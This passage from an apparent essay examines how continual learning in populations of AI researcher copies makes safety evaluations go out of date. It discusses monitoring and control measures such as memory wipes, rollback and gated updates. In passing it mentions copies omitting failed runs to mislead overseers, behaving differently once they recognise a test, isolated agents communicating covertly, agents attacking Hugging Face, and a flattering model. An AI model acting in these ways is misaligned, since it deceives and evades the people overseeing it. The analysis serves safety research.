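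Samuel Knoche raised the same concern earlier in *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, and adds that learning could change the concepts safety training depends on. A model that has been taught never to deceive its overseers could later come to classify leaving out a failed run as "tidying up", and so mislead people while still following the rule as it understands it. The keynote talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* makes the general point that many alignment and evaluation techniques assume a single base model that does not change.

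Developers can regain some of the advantage by training the system again. The last-mover essay suggests giving a learning system a small amount of character training every day before it goes back to work, so that safety training again comes last, at least until the next task. It also predicts that companies will keep their fastest-learning systems internal and release snapshots only as quickly as they can test them. That would protect the public better than the company, because in a plan for automated alignment research, the copies doing the research are the internal system, and they would have kept learning since the latest tested snapshot.

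### Testing how a system learns

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose that evaluators study a system's *trajectory*, the path its behavioural profile takes as it learns, as well as the profile it starts with. They want to know which profiles the system could reach, how likely each one is, and where a particular running system is heading. Their main tool is a *trajectory elicitation sandbox*, a controlled setting in which the system can learn under observation:

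1. Evaluators run the system through many sessions, with several trajectories in parallel. They can write the tasks themselves, simulate colleagues who react to its work, or let the system choose what to do next.
2. After each piece of work, the system gets feedback from a fixed rule, a simulated person or its own reflection, and learns from it as it would in real use.
3. At regular intervals, evaluators switch off its learning and test its capabilities and propensities.
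4. They switch the learning back on and continue, which gives them a series of profiles instead of a single one.

The third step also helps with a problem that the Oxford essay raises about continuous testing. A system that learns from everything it does will learn from its tests, and may get better at passing them without becoming safer. It cannot learn from a test if its learning is off and the evaluators discard whatever it wrote during the test.

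The sandbox produces the data for a second tool, the *predictive monitor*. Each trajectory supplies examples of a system's state, what happened to it next and the profile evaluators measured afterwards. A monitor trained on enough of these could estimate, for instance, the chance that a population's hacking skill will pass a set limit next month. It should also warn when its forecasts are becoming unreliable. The working example that Pacchiardi and colleagues cite predicts how a model's behaviour changes within its context window, which is far easier than forecasting months of research.

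One argument for forecasts is that testing a general-purpose system after every update is infeasible, especially if it learns separately from each user. A research population with one shared memory is easier to test because evaluators can concentrate on a single system. They would still want forecasts, because the population keeps learning while they wait for test results.

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose these tools in a position paper. They did not build a sandbox for a research population or measure how far such a population drifts, and they give two reasons the tools might fail.

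#### Sensitivity to small differences

A tiny error in today's measurements can make a weather forecast for next month useless, even though forecasters understand the physics of the atmosphere well. Learning systems might behave the same way. Two populations could start out identical except that a copy in one of them saved a note about a software fault. Other copies find the note, change their experiments and write notes of their own, and after a few months the two populations may have quite different skills.

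If, for example, the difference between the two doubled every week, a difference of one part in a thousand would grow about a thousandfold in ten weeks and affect the whole profile. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely would extend a useful forecast by only another ten weeks.

Averages may be easier to predict than details, as climate is easier to predict than weather, so a developer might be able to forecast a population's general programming ability without knowing which copy will make which discovery. But Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that even if a system's long-run averages do not depend on its starting point, we cannot infer from this how it will behave over a limited period. This matters for a safety case for a six-month research programme, which depends on the population's behaviour during those six months.

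#### More than one end state

The second obstacle is that a system may be able to settle into any of several patterns. Such a pattern is called an *attractor* because the system moves towards it from any nearby starting point. Pacchiardi and colleagues give the example of a Hopfield network, a simple neural network that stores several patterns and settles into whichever is closest to where it starts. Someone who always starts the network near the same pattern will never see the others.

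Copies in a research population might come to report failures routinely if the early notes describe failed experiments, or learn to leave failures out if the early notes describe only successes. Either habit could sustain itself, because copies would keep retrieving and imitating the notes already in memory. The habit of honest reporting might happen to develop in every sandbox run, while the real population developed the other one.

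Showing that either obstacle exists is much easier than showing that it doesn't. Two runs that start almost identically and then move rapidly apart are evidence of sensitivity, and one run that settles into a bad pattern proves that the pattern is possible. But if 100 independent runs all end well, evaluators can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 3% of such runs would end badly. That bound applies only to conditions like those in the sandbox. A real population would be larger and work for longer, on research problems that nobody could write out in advance. The copies might also have recognised the sandbox as a test and behaved differently there.

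Neither obstacle is inevitable. Pacchiardi and colleagues say that how often these obstacles occur is an empirical question, and they recommend studying it by running sandboxes on existing systems that have memory. They give the same answer to the pessimistic view that no general-purpose learning system could avoid these obstacles.

### A simple model of expiry

Even if a population learned perfectly smoothly, its tests would still go out of date. The following model shows how soon, using numbers chosen purely for illustration. Measure a copy's capability by the length of task it can complete half the time, so that one *doubling* means it can handle tasks twice as long. Suppose that:

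- capability rises by *g* doublings a month
- evaluators take a snapshot every *T* months
- results arrive *e* months after each snapshot.

With *T* = 3 and *e* = 1, evaluators take a snapshot on 1 January and report on 1 February. They take the next one on 1 April and report on 1 May. On 30 April, the developer is still relying on the January snapshot, although the population has been learning for almost four months since then. The largest gap between the population and its last tested snapshot is therefore

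*g*(*T* + *e*)

If *g* = 0.25, the gap reaches one doubling. By the day the results arrive, the population has gained a quarter of a doubling since it was tested.

Now suppose that the safety case has a margin of *m* doublings, the most that capability can rise before the argument stops applying. The developer needs *g*(*T* + *e*) ≤ *m*, which means

*T* + *e* ≤ *m*/*g*

With a margin of half a doubling, *T* + *e* can be at most two months. If testing takes one month, the developer needs a new snapshot every month. If testing takes longer than two months, every result will be too old when it arrives, however often the developer takes snapshots.

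| Time for capability to double | Largest gap with *T* = 3 and *e* = 1 | Longest *T* + *e* for a margin of half a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 0.57 doublings | 3.5 months |
| 4 months | 1 doubling | 2 months |
| 2 months | 2 doublings | 1 month |

The Oxford essay says that an evaluation of a learning system has a "half-life". In this model it is closer to a use-by date, because the safety case applies in full until the margin runs out and then stops applying. Nobody knows that date precisely. If *g* could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5, the safety case for a snapshot with a margin of half a doubling could expire after anywhere from one to five months, and a cautious developer would have to plan for one month.

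Each dangerous skill needs its own calculation, and the skill that uses up its margin first determines how often evaluators need to test.

### Creep through small updates

Frequent testing does not help if the developer compares each version only with the one before, as in the earlier example of 1% weekly gains. Larger steps use up the margin in fewer updates. If each update adds 3%, every update stays within a 5% limit, but the twelfth takes the population past a margin of half a doubling, or about 41%. After twenty updates, the population is about 81% more capable than the snapshot in the safety case, since 1.03²⁰ is about 1.81.

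Detecting steps this small would take very large tests. Suppose an update raises a copy's score by 3%, from 50% to 51.5%. On a test of 400 independent tasks, the difference between two versions' scores has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so the improvement would be too small to distinguish from random variation. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual level of statistical significance, evaluators would need about 17,000 tasks for each version.

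The comparison with the original snapshot is much easier. If the pass rate rose by the same proportion with each of the twenty updates, it would go from 50% to about 90%, and even a short test would reveal the change. This comparison is also more relevant to the safety case. But evaluators need to keep some tests hard enough that the improved population cannot pass nearly all of them, or scores will stop rising even if capability continues to rise.

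Creep is harder to track in a system that learns continuously, because there are no obvious versions to compare. The Oxford essay asks whether a model becomes a new version after a million interactions or ten million. When thousands of copies add notes to a shared memory every few minutes, no single note looks like an update that needs approval, so the developer has to decide in advance when to stop and measure the total change.

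### Why pooled experience matters

The model of expiry assumes that capability rises at a steady rate. A population that shares its experience could instead improve very quickly at first and then slow down. Suppose that its gain, in doublings, is

0.3 × log₂(1 + *E*/10)

where *E* is the amount of useful experience in copy-years, and one copy-year is one copy working for a year. The first ten copy-years raise capability by 0.3 doublings, or about 23%. The next 0.3 takes another 20 copy-years, and the one after that takes 40. Both the 0.3 and the 10 are assumptions. No experiment supplies them.

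Ten thousand copies working for 30 days accumulate about 822 copy-years. How much they gain depends on whether they share what they learn, and on how much of it is new to the others:

| Population | Gain in first 30 days | Gain in next 30 days | Time to gain half a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy working alone | 0.004 doublings | 0.004 doublings | 22 years |
| 10,000 copies that share everything, with 1% of it new | 0.26 doublings | 0.16 doublings | 79 days |
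| 10,000 copies that share everything, with all of it new | 1.9 doublings | 0.3 doublings | 19 hours |

A margin that would last one copy for 22 years could last the whole population less than a day. The middle row may be more realistic, since copies of one model working on one programme will often learn the same things, but 1% is also a guess.

The results depend heavily on the assumptions. If each doubling adds 0.1 instead of 0.3, the first-month gain in the bottom row falls from 1.9 to about 0.64. If the population needs 1,000 copy-years instead of ten for its first 0.3 doublings, the gain falls to 0.26. Whatever the exact numbers, a larger population reaches any given amount of pooled experience sooner, provided that its copies learn different things and can use what the others have learned.

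Evaluators should test most often just after the copies begin to share their work, and again after any change that could restart rapid learning, such as a better way of searching the memory or a retrained model. If copies share everything and all of it is new, the population gains about 2.5 doublings in four months, three-quarters of it in the first month. A test every three months would miss this period of fastest gain. By the end of a year, the monthly gain would be only about 0.03 doublings, and the same schedule would be more than adequate.

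It also affects the size of the sandbox. A sandbox with 100 copies would accumulate only a hundredth as much experience as the real population in the same 30 days. If all the experience were new, the sandbox copies would gain 0.26 doublings while the real population gained 1.9. Evaluators would have to run the sandbox for more than eight years to match the real population's experience.

### Evidence on real rates

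The available studies measure how quickly companies produce better models or how much AI speeds up research. None measures drift in a research population, so they can suggest a plausible range for *g* but not its value.

The most familiar figures are for *time horizons*. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. Knoche reports that the horizon doubled about every seven months over six years, and that the pace since 2024 may have been closer to every four or five months. These rates give a *g* of about 0.14 and 0.2 to 0.25, respectively. But the trend comes from different models, each tested afresh and built by companies with rapidly growing resources. A single population might improve much more slowly if its weights were fixed, or faster for a while if it pooled its experience well.

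#### The strength of the feedback loop

The previous section left open whether AI research speeds up further AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates the strength of this effect. It examines when progress would be a *self-sustaining acceleration*, meaning it would keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the computing power for training stayed the same.

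They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. If one extra point makes research 10% more productive, they estimate that training eventually becomes about 10% more efficient, which adds about 0.65 of a point to the next model. Because each extra point leads to less than one further point, the loop cannot sustain an acceleration by itself. For an extra point to add a full point to the next model, it would have to raise research productivity by about 15%.

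Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure at 9% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic staff later reported that AI made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the loop even weaker. However, 9% is an average over the whole period, and they see ample evidence that the gain per point has been rising.

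So AI progress was probably not yet sustaining its own acceleration over the period they studied, although they stress that both the data and the model are very uncertain. Lermen's simple equation, in which twice the ability produces twice the progress, therefore looks too strong for recent years. This finding is less reassuring about a tested population, because a small margin would run out at nearly the same time whether or not the equation is too strong.

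Cunningham and colleagues also expect progress to come in spurts. AI may rapidly improve the parts of model training where results are easy to check, then reach a limit. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity, for instance, can become at most twice as fast. Tests scheduled by the average rate of improvement would be too infrequent during a spurt.

#### Why fast progress is hard to interpret

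A benchmark trend cannot show whether progress is feeding on itself. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, compares two effects of a small improvement in AI research ability. It makes later research more productive, but it also uses up some of the easier discoveries. Burtsev's *recursive reproduction number* is the first effect divided by the second:

*R* = (fraction of the gain that reaches the next system × possible gain in research productivity) / rate at which research gets harder

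An improvement leads to larger improvements in later cycles if *R* is above 1, and its effect fades if *R* is below 1. A company with a lot of money and computing power can make fast progress even while its *R* is below 1, and another company's *R* can pass 1 while its progress still looks ordinary.

The length of the development cycle limits how fast an improvement can grow. If *R* is 1.5 and a new model takes six months to build, then in Burtsev's model even unlimited research activity cannot make an improvement grow by more than a factor of 1.5 every six months. The model is about successor systems, but the same reasoning suggests that shared notes deserve particular attention, because one copy's lesson can reach the others in minutes. If learning through notes ever passed the threshold of *R* = 1, its gains could grow much faster than those from retraining. There is no evidence yet that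 it has, and Burtsev also shows that increasing difficulty can bring *R* back below 1.

Sharing results can also make growth self-sustaining. Suppose each improvement at either of two laboratories leads to an average of 0.7 further improvements there and 0.4 at the other. Neither laboratory would sustain growth alone, but together they produce 1.1 new improvements for each original one. Two teams of copies that exchange their results could behave similarly. Evaluators who studied each team in isolation would then wrongly predict that the population's progress would fade.

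#### What Anthropic's figures show

The most direct evidence on the pace of research inside a company comes from Anthropic, though two of its recent reports seem at first to disagree. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, says that the company's internal measures do not show a sustained doubling in the pace of development attributable to AI, and that the model is still far from able to replace the company's research scientists and engineers.

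On 5 November, METR published an outside review of the same question. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and attributed most of it to AI. It also saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks to further progress.

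The two findings are compatible. If AI caused most but not all of a 1.9-fold acceleration, its contribution is probably below twofold, although the upper end of METR's interval would allow more. METR also looked at unreleased models, including one whose training ended in September or October. Anthropic's statement therefore does not show that the pace was steady, and it may already describe an earlier stage.

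Outsiders cannot fully check METR's conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence could be interpreted in several ways. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says that many of METR's conclusions match his own, but that publishing the causes of the speedup could help other companies go faster.

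Staff impressions support the same conclusion but are less reliable, because they come from informal polls and interviews. According to the Indian Express, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. A real doubling of research productivity would meet Cunningham and colleagues' 15% threshold as long as the two models were no more than about five index points apart. But the reported doubling probably overstates the change in research productivity, since people may finish their own tasks much faster while experiments still hold up the research as a whole.

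Even a pace of 1.9, if it applied to drift, would raise *g* in the retesting example from 0.25 to 0.475 doublings a month and cut the longest safe *T* + *e* from two months to just over one. Testing takes one month of that, so evaluators would have to take a new snapshot every day or two. METR's review took 11 weeks. It was a different and broader kind of investigation than a capability test, but a test that took as long would be too slow even at the original rate.

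A developer could measure *g* much more directly by saving a dated snapshot of the population's shared memory each month, attaching each snapshot to the same tested weights, and running the same tests on all of them. With the weights and tests unchanged, any steady rise in the scores would come from what the population had learned. Repeating the tests with notes from only 10, 100 or 1,000 of the copies would show how much pooling adds and provide measured numbers to replace the model's assumed ones.

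## Ways of holding the level and what they cost

A developer could use monthly snapshots of the shared memory to measure how fast a population is drifting, but would still have to decide what to do about it. Some measures keep the population's ability close to the vetted level. Others let it rise and only ensure that somebody has tested it, which is not enough if the plan is to stay at human parity. Most of these measures are either ordinary engineering practice or untested proposals. There is little experimental evidence on how they would affect a research population, so most estimates of their downsides have to come from simple models.

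### Wiping the memory

The simplest measure is to leave the weights alone and wipe the copies' notes every month, which limits drift to what one month of notes can add. The wipe also removes bad habits, false summaries and any unwanted goals that have begun to spread through the notes.

Wiping also makes the population easier to test, because each month starts from the same state. Evaluators can run a full month in a large enough sandbox, test the copies on the last day, when they are most capable, and repeat this several times.

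Whether a month is short enough depends on how quickly the copies learn. On the illustrative learning curve in the previous section, 10,000 copies that share everything gain 0.26 doublings in 30 days if 1% of each copy's experience is new to the others, which is well within a margin of half a doubling. If all of it is new, they use up the margin in 19 hours, and the developer would have to wipe the memory more than once a day.

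Wiping the copies' memories does not prevent capability drift caused by software and papers that stay on the cluster, or by training a new model on the month's work. The technique is familiar, since a chatbot without a memory feature forgets everything at the end of a session. Nobody knows how much long-term research a population could do if its memories were wiped.

#### A project that needs six months of findings

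Suppose each month's findings in a project build on earlier ones. A population that keeps its library finishes the project in six months, but one that starts each month with nothing repeats the first month's work indefinitely.

A sensible developer would have people write up the findings and give the report to the wiped copies, which then have to relearn them. Say that relearning takes a fraction *r* of the time the findings originally took. If the copies inherit *K* months of findings, they spend *rK* of the next month catching up and have the rest for new work:

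*K*ₙ₊₁ = *K*ₙ + (1 − *rK*ₙ)

With *r* at 10%, the population has 1 month of findings after the first month, 1.9 after the second and 2.7 after the third. It reaches six shortly before the end of the ninth month. With *r* at 20%, it never reaches six, because relearning five months of findings would take up a whole month. The total cannot exceed 1/*r* months, so a six-month project can be finished only if *r* is below about 17%.

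The population with the library drifts further. If 1% of its experience is new, it gains 0.77 doublings over the six months and passes the half-doubling margin on day 79. The developer could stop it after two months, spend a month testing it, and make a new safety case at the level it has reached by then. The remaining four months would add another 0.35 doublings, which fits within a new margin.

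| Treatment of the memory | Time to finish | Largest rise above the first snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| Wiped monthly, nothing carried over | Never | 0.26 doublings |
| Wiped monthly, findings relearned in 10% of the original time | Almost 9 months | 0.26 doublings, plus what the report teaches |
| Kept, with one month-long re-test | 7 months | 0.77 doublings |

With these numbers, keeping the library and testing again is faster than wiping the library. But a re-test does not lower the population's ability, so if the plan sets a fixed ceiling at half a doubling above the first snapshot, the population has to stop learning after 79 days, with less than half of the project done.

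### Memory that people can read

Developers can also keep the memory as plain text and remove only the parts that worry them. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that a filter can then check what a copy has retained as well as what it was shown. If the system moves too far from the tested version, the developer can remove the memories.

A small team could feasibly read everything the copies save. If 10,000 copies each save 100 words a day, they produce a million words a day. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000, so eight or nine people could read each day's output once.

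Judging the effects of the notes is harder than reading them. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, each lesson was harmless by itself, but agents that retrieved several of them carried out more harmful tasks. Reviewers would therefore have to test the copies with and without whole batches of notes, and they could still miss notes that have an effect only in combination with another batch. Shared programs are also text, but checking one takes much longer than reading a note.

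The main drawback is that the copies may not be able to learn everything they need from text. According to the essay, readable, bounded updates will probably be enough for most learning on the job, but the hardest work, such as mathematics or cancer research, may need unbounded changes to the weights, as Byrnes argues. If alignment research is that hard, a text-only population would miss some of the most valuable results. Text also weakens security, because an agent whose learning is all stored in ordinary files could start new copies of itself elsewhere without stealing any weights. The essay nevertheless presents shared memories that nobody can read as the greater concern, and coding agents already work with text files.

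### Separate groups

A developer could also let the copies learn but share what they learn only within small groups, each with its own memory. If 10,000 copies are split into 100 groups of 100, and all of a group's experience is new to its members, the group gains 0.26 doublings in the first 30 days, whereas a single pool of 10,000 would gain 1.9. The half-doubling margin lasts 79 days instead of 19 hours. Evaluators can also build a sandbox as large as a real group, so they don't have to compare a small test population with a huge working one.

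The drawback is that the groups duplicate work. In the worst case, all 100 groups learn the same things, and the developer pays for 10,000 copies but gets the accumulated knowledge of 100. When two groups reach the same result independently, that gives some confirmation of it, though the groups start with the same weights and probably tend to miss the same errors. Testing also becomes less complete, because the groups will develop differently. If one group in 100 has gone wrong and evaluators test ten at random, they have a 90% chance of missing it.

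Retraining can undo the separation in a single step if the developer trains the next model on every group's work. The groups may also find ways to communicate, as supposedly isolated agents investigated by METR did. Separation is a familiar way to get independent checks on a result, but it is untested as a way to slow capability growth.

### Limits on how far the weights can move

If text cannot carry the work, developers may have to let the weights change and try to limit the distance. One way to measure that distance is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which compares how likely two versions of a model are to produce each possible output *y*:

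*D* = Σ *p*ₜ(*y*) ln(*p*ₜ(*y*) / *p*₀(*y*))

Here *p*₀ belongs to the tested snapshot and *p*ₜ to the updated model. The sum covers everything a copy might write in a session. *D* is zero if the two models behave identically. Developers often add a penalty of this kind when they train chat models by reinforcement learning, to keep the model close to its starting point.

A limit on *D* also limits how much the chance of any outcome can change. Suppose *D* is capped at 0.02 for a whole session. A research task that the snapshot completed in 20% of sessions can then rise to about 28% at most, and a dangerous act that occurred in 0.1% of sessions can rise to about 1.2%. The limit applies to all behaviour, so a developer who tightens it to rule out dangerous behaviour also gives up much of the useful behaviour. Even at 0.02, if 10,000 copies run one session each, the expected number of dangerous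 acts could rise from 10 to about 120.

The limit has to cover the whole session. A copy might write 100,000 tokens in a session, so an allowance of 0.001 per token would add up to 100, which is practically no limit. The limit also has to apply to the copies' difference from the tested snapshot, not from last week's version, or small changes will add up. Limiting changes to the weights doesn't prevent improvements in the copies' notes and tools.

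#### Updates that shrink differences

Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that developers choose *contractive* update rules, under which two slightly different versions of a system become more alike as they go through the same experiences. Forecasts can then reach much further ahead than in the weather-like case from the previous section, where small differences grow until forecasts fail.

Predictable learning can still be fast, and two populations might converge on the same very high level of skill. A contractive rule also limits the level if each step is small. For example, if a week of work adds at most one point to a skill score and 10% of all earlier gains fade each week, the total gain cannot exceed ten points. But at that rate, a lesson from the first week has only about 6% of its original effect after six months. Although the copies forget gradually instead of all at once, this is still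 a serious problem for a long project.

The kind of experience a system seeks also matters. According to Pacchiardi and colleagues, a system built to be curious reaches states that others never visit, but its path is more sensitive to small differences. One built to avoid surprises is steadier, but may settle into a pattern it cannot leave. A good researcher has to look for surprising results, so the steadier design would probably do worse research. These are design proposals, without experiments to show how well they work.

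### Holding updates back and undoing them

Developers can let a population learn freely but keep the results out of use until evaluators have tested them. The working copies use an approved version of the memory and weights, while new lessons go into a candidate version. Ordinary model releases already work this way. This method covers notes, tools and retraining, but the copies can still learn within a session.

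Updating the working copies only from tested snapshots delays the spread of what each copy learns. If evaluators take a snapshot every three months and need a month to test it, a lesson learned on 2 January misses the January snapshot, enters the April one and reaches the working copies on 1 May. Other copies may spend those four months repeating a mistake that one copy has already learned to avoid.

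A pass is also weaker evidence of safety if the developer can revise and resubmit an update until it passes. If a test passes 5% of unsafe updates and each attempt is independent, an update that remains unsafe has a 64% chance of passing within 20 attempts. Evaluators can reduce this risk by keeping some tests in reserve and by requiring developers to explain why the earlier version failed.

*Gated adaptation*, another proposal from Pacchiardi and colleagues, limits experience instead. The system stops learning once its experience reaches the limit of what evaluators can reliably forecast. If sandbox tests support forecasts up to 500 copy-years of experience, 10,000 copies together reach that limit in about 18 days. They can keep working after that, but without saving new lessons.

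Their *circuit-breakers* work more like an emergency stop. When a monitor finds that the system is becoming unpredictable or moving towards a pattern that evaluators have not studied, the circuit-breaker pauses learning or returns the system to an earlier state. For a research population, that means restoring the weights, memory and tools together, because restoring the weights alone would leave the copies with all their later notes.

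Rollback has worked for ordinary products. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering. Rolling back a research population would lose more learning. With monthly snapshots, the average loss is half a month per copy, or about 410 copy-years for 10,000 copies. A developer would be reluctant to give that up over a vague alarm. Rollback also can't undo what the copies have already done, and it doesn't help if the trouble began before the snapshot.

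### Improving only the skills that safety needs

Developers might allow improvement in the few safety skills the plan needs most, such as designing honesty tests, and block it everywhere else. But training rarely affects only its target. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a case in which rewarding a "Nerdy" personality made a model mention goblins more often, and another in which training models on narrow kinds of misbehaviour made them behave badly much more widely.

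Chen, Wen and Kirchner's results are more encouraging, because their methods made small models behave better without making them generally more capable. But they trained the models to be honest or to resist manipulation, whereas a copy that gets better at designing honesty tests is improving as a researcher. The same programming and statistics skills would help it with other work.

A narrow improvement also speeds up only part of a project. Suppose safety-specific judgement takes 30% of a project's time, and programming and running experiments take the rest. Doubling the copies' speed at judgement shortens the project by only 15%. To save more, the developer has to let them improve at programming too, which is one of the skills most likely to make them dangerous.

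#### Repeating the alignment training

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests daily character training, along the lines of a protocol by Jackson and colleagues, to correct what the copies are inclined to do. If a copy handled a new situation badly on Monday, developers could train it to do better on Tuesday instead of waiting for the next model. According to the essay, this may not work, because methods that teach a system new skills efficiently may be less good at teaching it to behave.

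The evidence for daily safety training is mixed so far. Extra safety training only partly repaired one of Shao and colleagues' self-trained models, though that was a single attempt and not a daily routine. Daily safety training also doesn't limit capability. If it changes the weights, the population has new weights every day and a developer who had kept them frozen loses that protection, so it suits a population whose weights are changing anyway.

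### Tested snapshots outside, a learning system inside

A company could combine several of these measures by keeping its learning system internal and releasing only tested snapshots. The essay considers this plausible for systems with unbounded updates. Customers would replace each snapshot with the next, and a few trusted partners might use the learning system itself for difficult research. The essay assumes that competition from openly available learning systems does not force the company to release more, and that regulators do not object to a large gap between the internal and public versions.

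This arrangement works well for customers, because the system they use stays as it was when evaluators examined it. But if snapshots are three months apart and testing takes a month, an internal population whose capability doubles every four months can reach twice the level in the latest evaluation report by the time the next one comes out.

The least vetted system is therefore the one doing the alignment research. It may also have much more access than the public version, because its work could involve the company's code, computing cluster and training data. Testing for release does little to reduce this risk unless the company resets the internal population to the tested snapshot or pauses its learning while evaluators catch up. Both options slow the research, so a company using the population to build its next model will have a strong incentive to avoid them.

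### Rules for products that change after approval

Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that their design measures are voluntary, and that market pressure and reputation will persuade only some developers to adopt them. A binding version might resemble medical device regulation. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Manufacturers usually have to apply again before making a significant change.

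A *predetermined change control plan* is an exception to this. The manufacturer describes future changes when it first applies, and can make them without another application if the FDA authorises the plan. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan cover the changes, the method for developing and testing them, and their likely effects. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance also explains when a change still needs a new application.

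In a webinar on the previous edition, FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), FDA staff gave the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. Its plan allows retraining to make it faster if its accuracy stays above a set level. The manufacturer retrains it, finds that it processes images 20% faster with equivalent accuracy, and can release the update. To use the system with a different dose of the imaging drug, the manufacturer has to apply again, because the plan did not include that change.

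Two features of these plans would be useful for a research population. The staff advise manufacturers to compare each modified version with the original device and to assess the combined effect of all the changes, which guards against gradual drift. The earlier edition, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), also discusses updates that software makes automatically, even continuously, and suggests that manufacturers limit the range of these updates.

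There is little experience with medical devices that keep learning. Healthcare Dive reported that as of November 2024 the FDA had not authorised any adaptive AI device, although it had authorised change plans for other devices. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) describes a study that found such plans for only 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025. The Congressional Research Service said in June 2026 that the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device based on generative AI, the kind of AI that a research copy would use.

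The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to the systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 43(4), as adopted in 2024, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. Changes to a system that continues to learn do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance at the first assessment and included them in the technical documentation. The high-risk categories cover uses such as hiring, credit scoring and some medical devices, so they would probably not cover an alignment researcher that a company uses internally.

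The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and some of these rules depend on the computing power used in training. Wilf-Townsend (2025) warns in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* that such compute thresholds become less reliable if a model keeps gaining abilities after training. California's SB 53 has the same weakness. He suggests that regulators may want to govern how developers let their models change, or to examine individual running versions, though constantly monitoring those versions could threaten users' privacy.

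#### Why a medical device is easier to re-test

A cancer detector has one job, so evaluators can keep a set of images with known diagnoses and run every new version on them. They can then measure the share of cancers the detector finds and the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that evaluators can test a narrow learner like this after every step, but consider this infeasible for a general-purpose system.

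Even if a research population shares one memory, so that there is only one version to test, evaluators have to cover many tasks. Suppose they track 100 skills with a test that has a 5% false-alarm rate. If none of the skills has changed, five will still appear to have changed each time, on average. The evaluators can use a stricter threshold, but then they need much larger tests to detect real changes. Many research skills also lack an answer key, so human judges would have to score them, slowly and with some disagreement.

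The change plan would be hard to write. Unlike a manufacturer who can promise that retraining will only make a detector faster, a developer cannot list in advance what a research population will learn, because the research is meant to discover things nobody knows yet. The plan could still set limits on a few dangerous skills and require a new evaluation whenever the population reaches one of those limits.

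Narrow AI products can change very quickly. Wilf-Townsend reports that Cursor, a coding-assistant company, updates its Tab model several times a day. A code-suggestion model gets quick feedback when users accept or reject its suggestions, but an alignment researcher's mistake might not become apparent until the next model is in use.

### What company frameworks require

AI companies' own safety frameworks come closest to covering an internal research population. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of capability that could lead to severe harm. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a system that reaches the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. The "Critical" rule matters for an internal population because it applies before release. But it depends on measuring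 capability, and a population could reach "Critical" between two tests without anyone knowing.

OpenAI recognised part of this problem when it updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It said it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and that its evaluations therefore had to support more frequent testing. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary, supported the framework's attention to misaligned models in internal use but criticised the lack of a standard for how confident OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked.

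OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company assesses catastrophic risks under California and EU law. The process applies to covered models that OpenAI has deployed externally or, for risks from models that circumvent oversight, "in some cases internally." A population of AI researcher copies used only inside OpenAI could therefore fall outside the process.

OpenAI's practice has since moved towards earlier safeguards. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI said on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it was strengthening monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training. Axios reported the same day in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching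 the critical thresholds.

Anthropic relies more on regular reporting. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it publishes Risk Reports with some redactions and aims to have independent experts review them. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an unofficial summary, gives the interval between reports as three to six months. If capability doubled every four months and the safety case had a margin of half a doubling, the margin would last two months, so even reports every three months would be too infrequent to serve as the only re-test. Anthropic can test more often than it reports, and it would need to do so for a fast-learning population.

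The reports also depend on what the company chooses to examine and disclose. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, considers them valuable for transparency in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* but says they still rely largely on self-reporting. In April 2026, Anthropic changed the policy to let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, request outside reviews and approve the choice of reviewers. For a population that learns every day, those reviewers would need access to the current internal system, including its memory and tools, as well as the last released model.

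## Whether plans to stay at human parity survive

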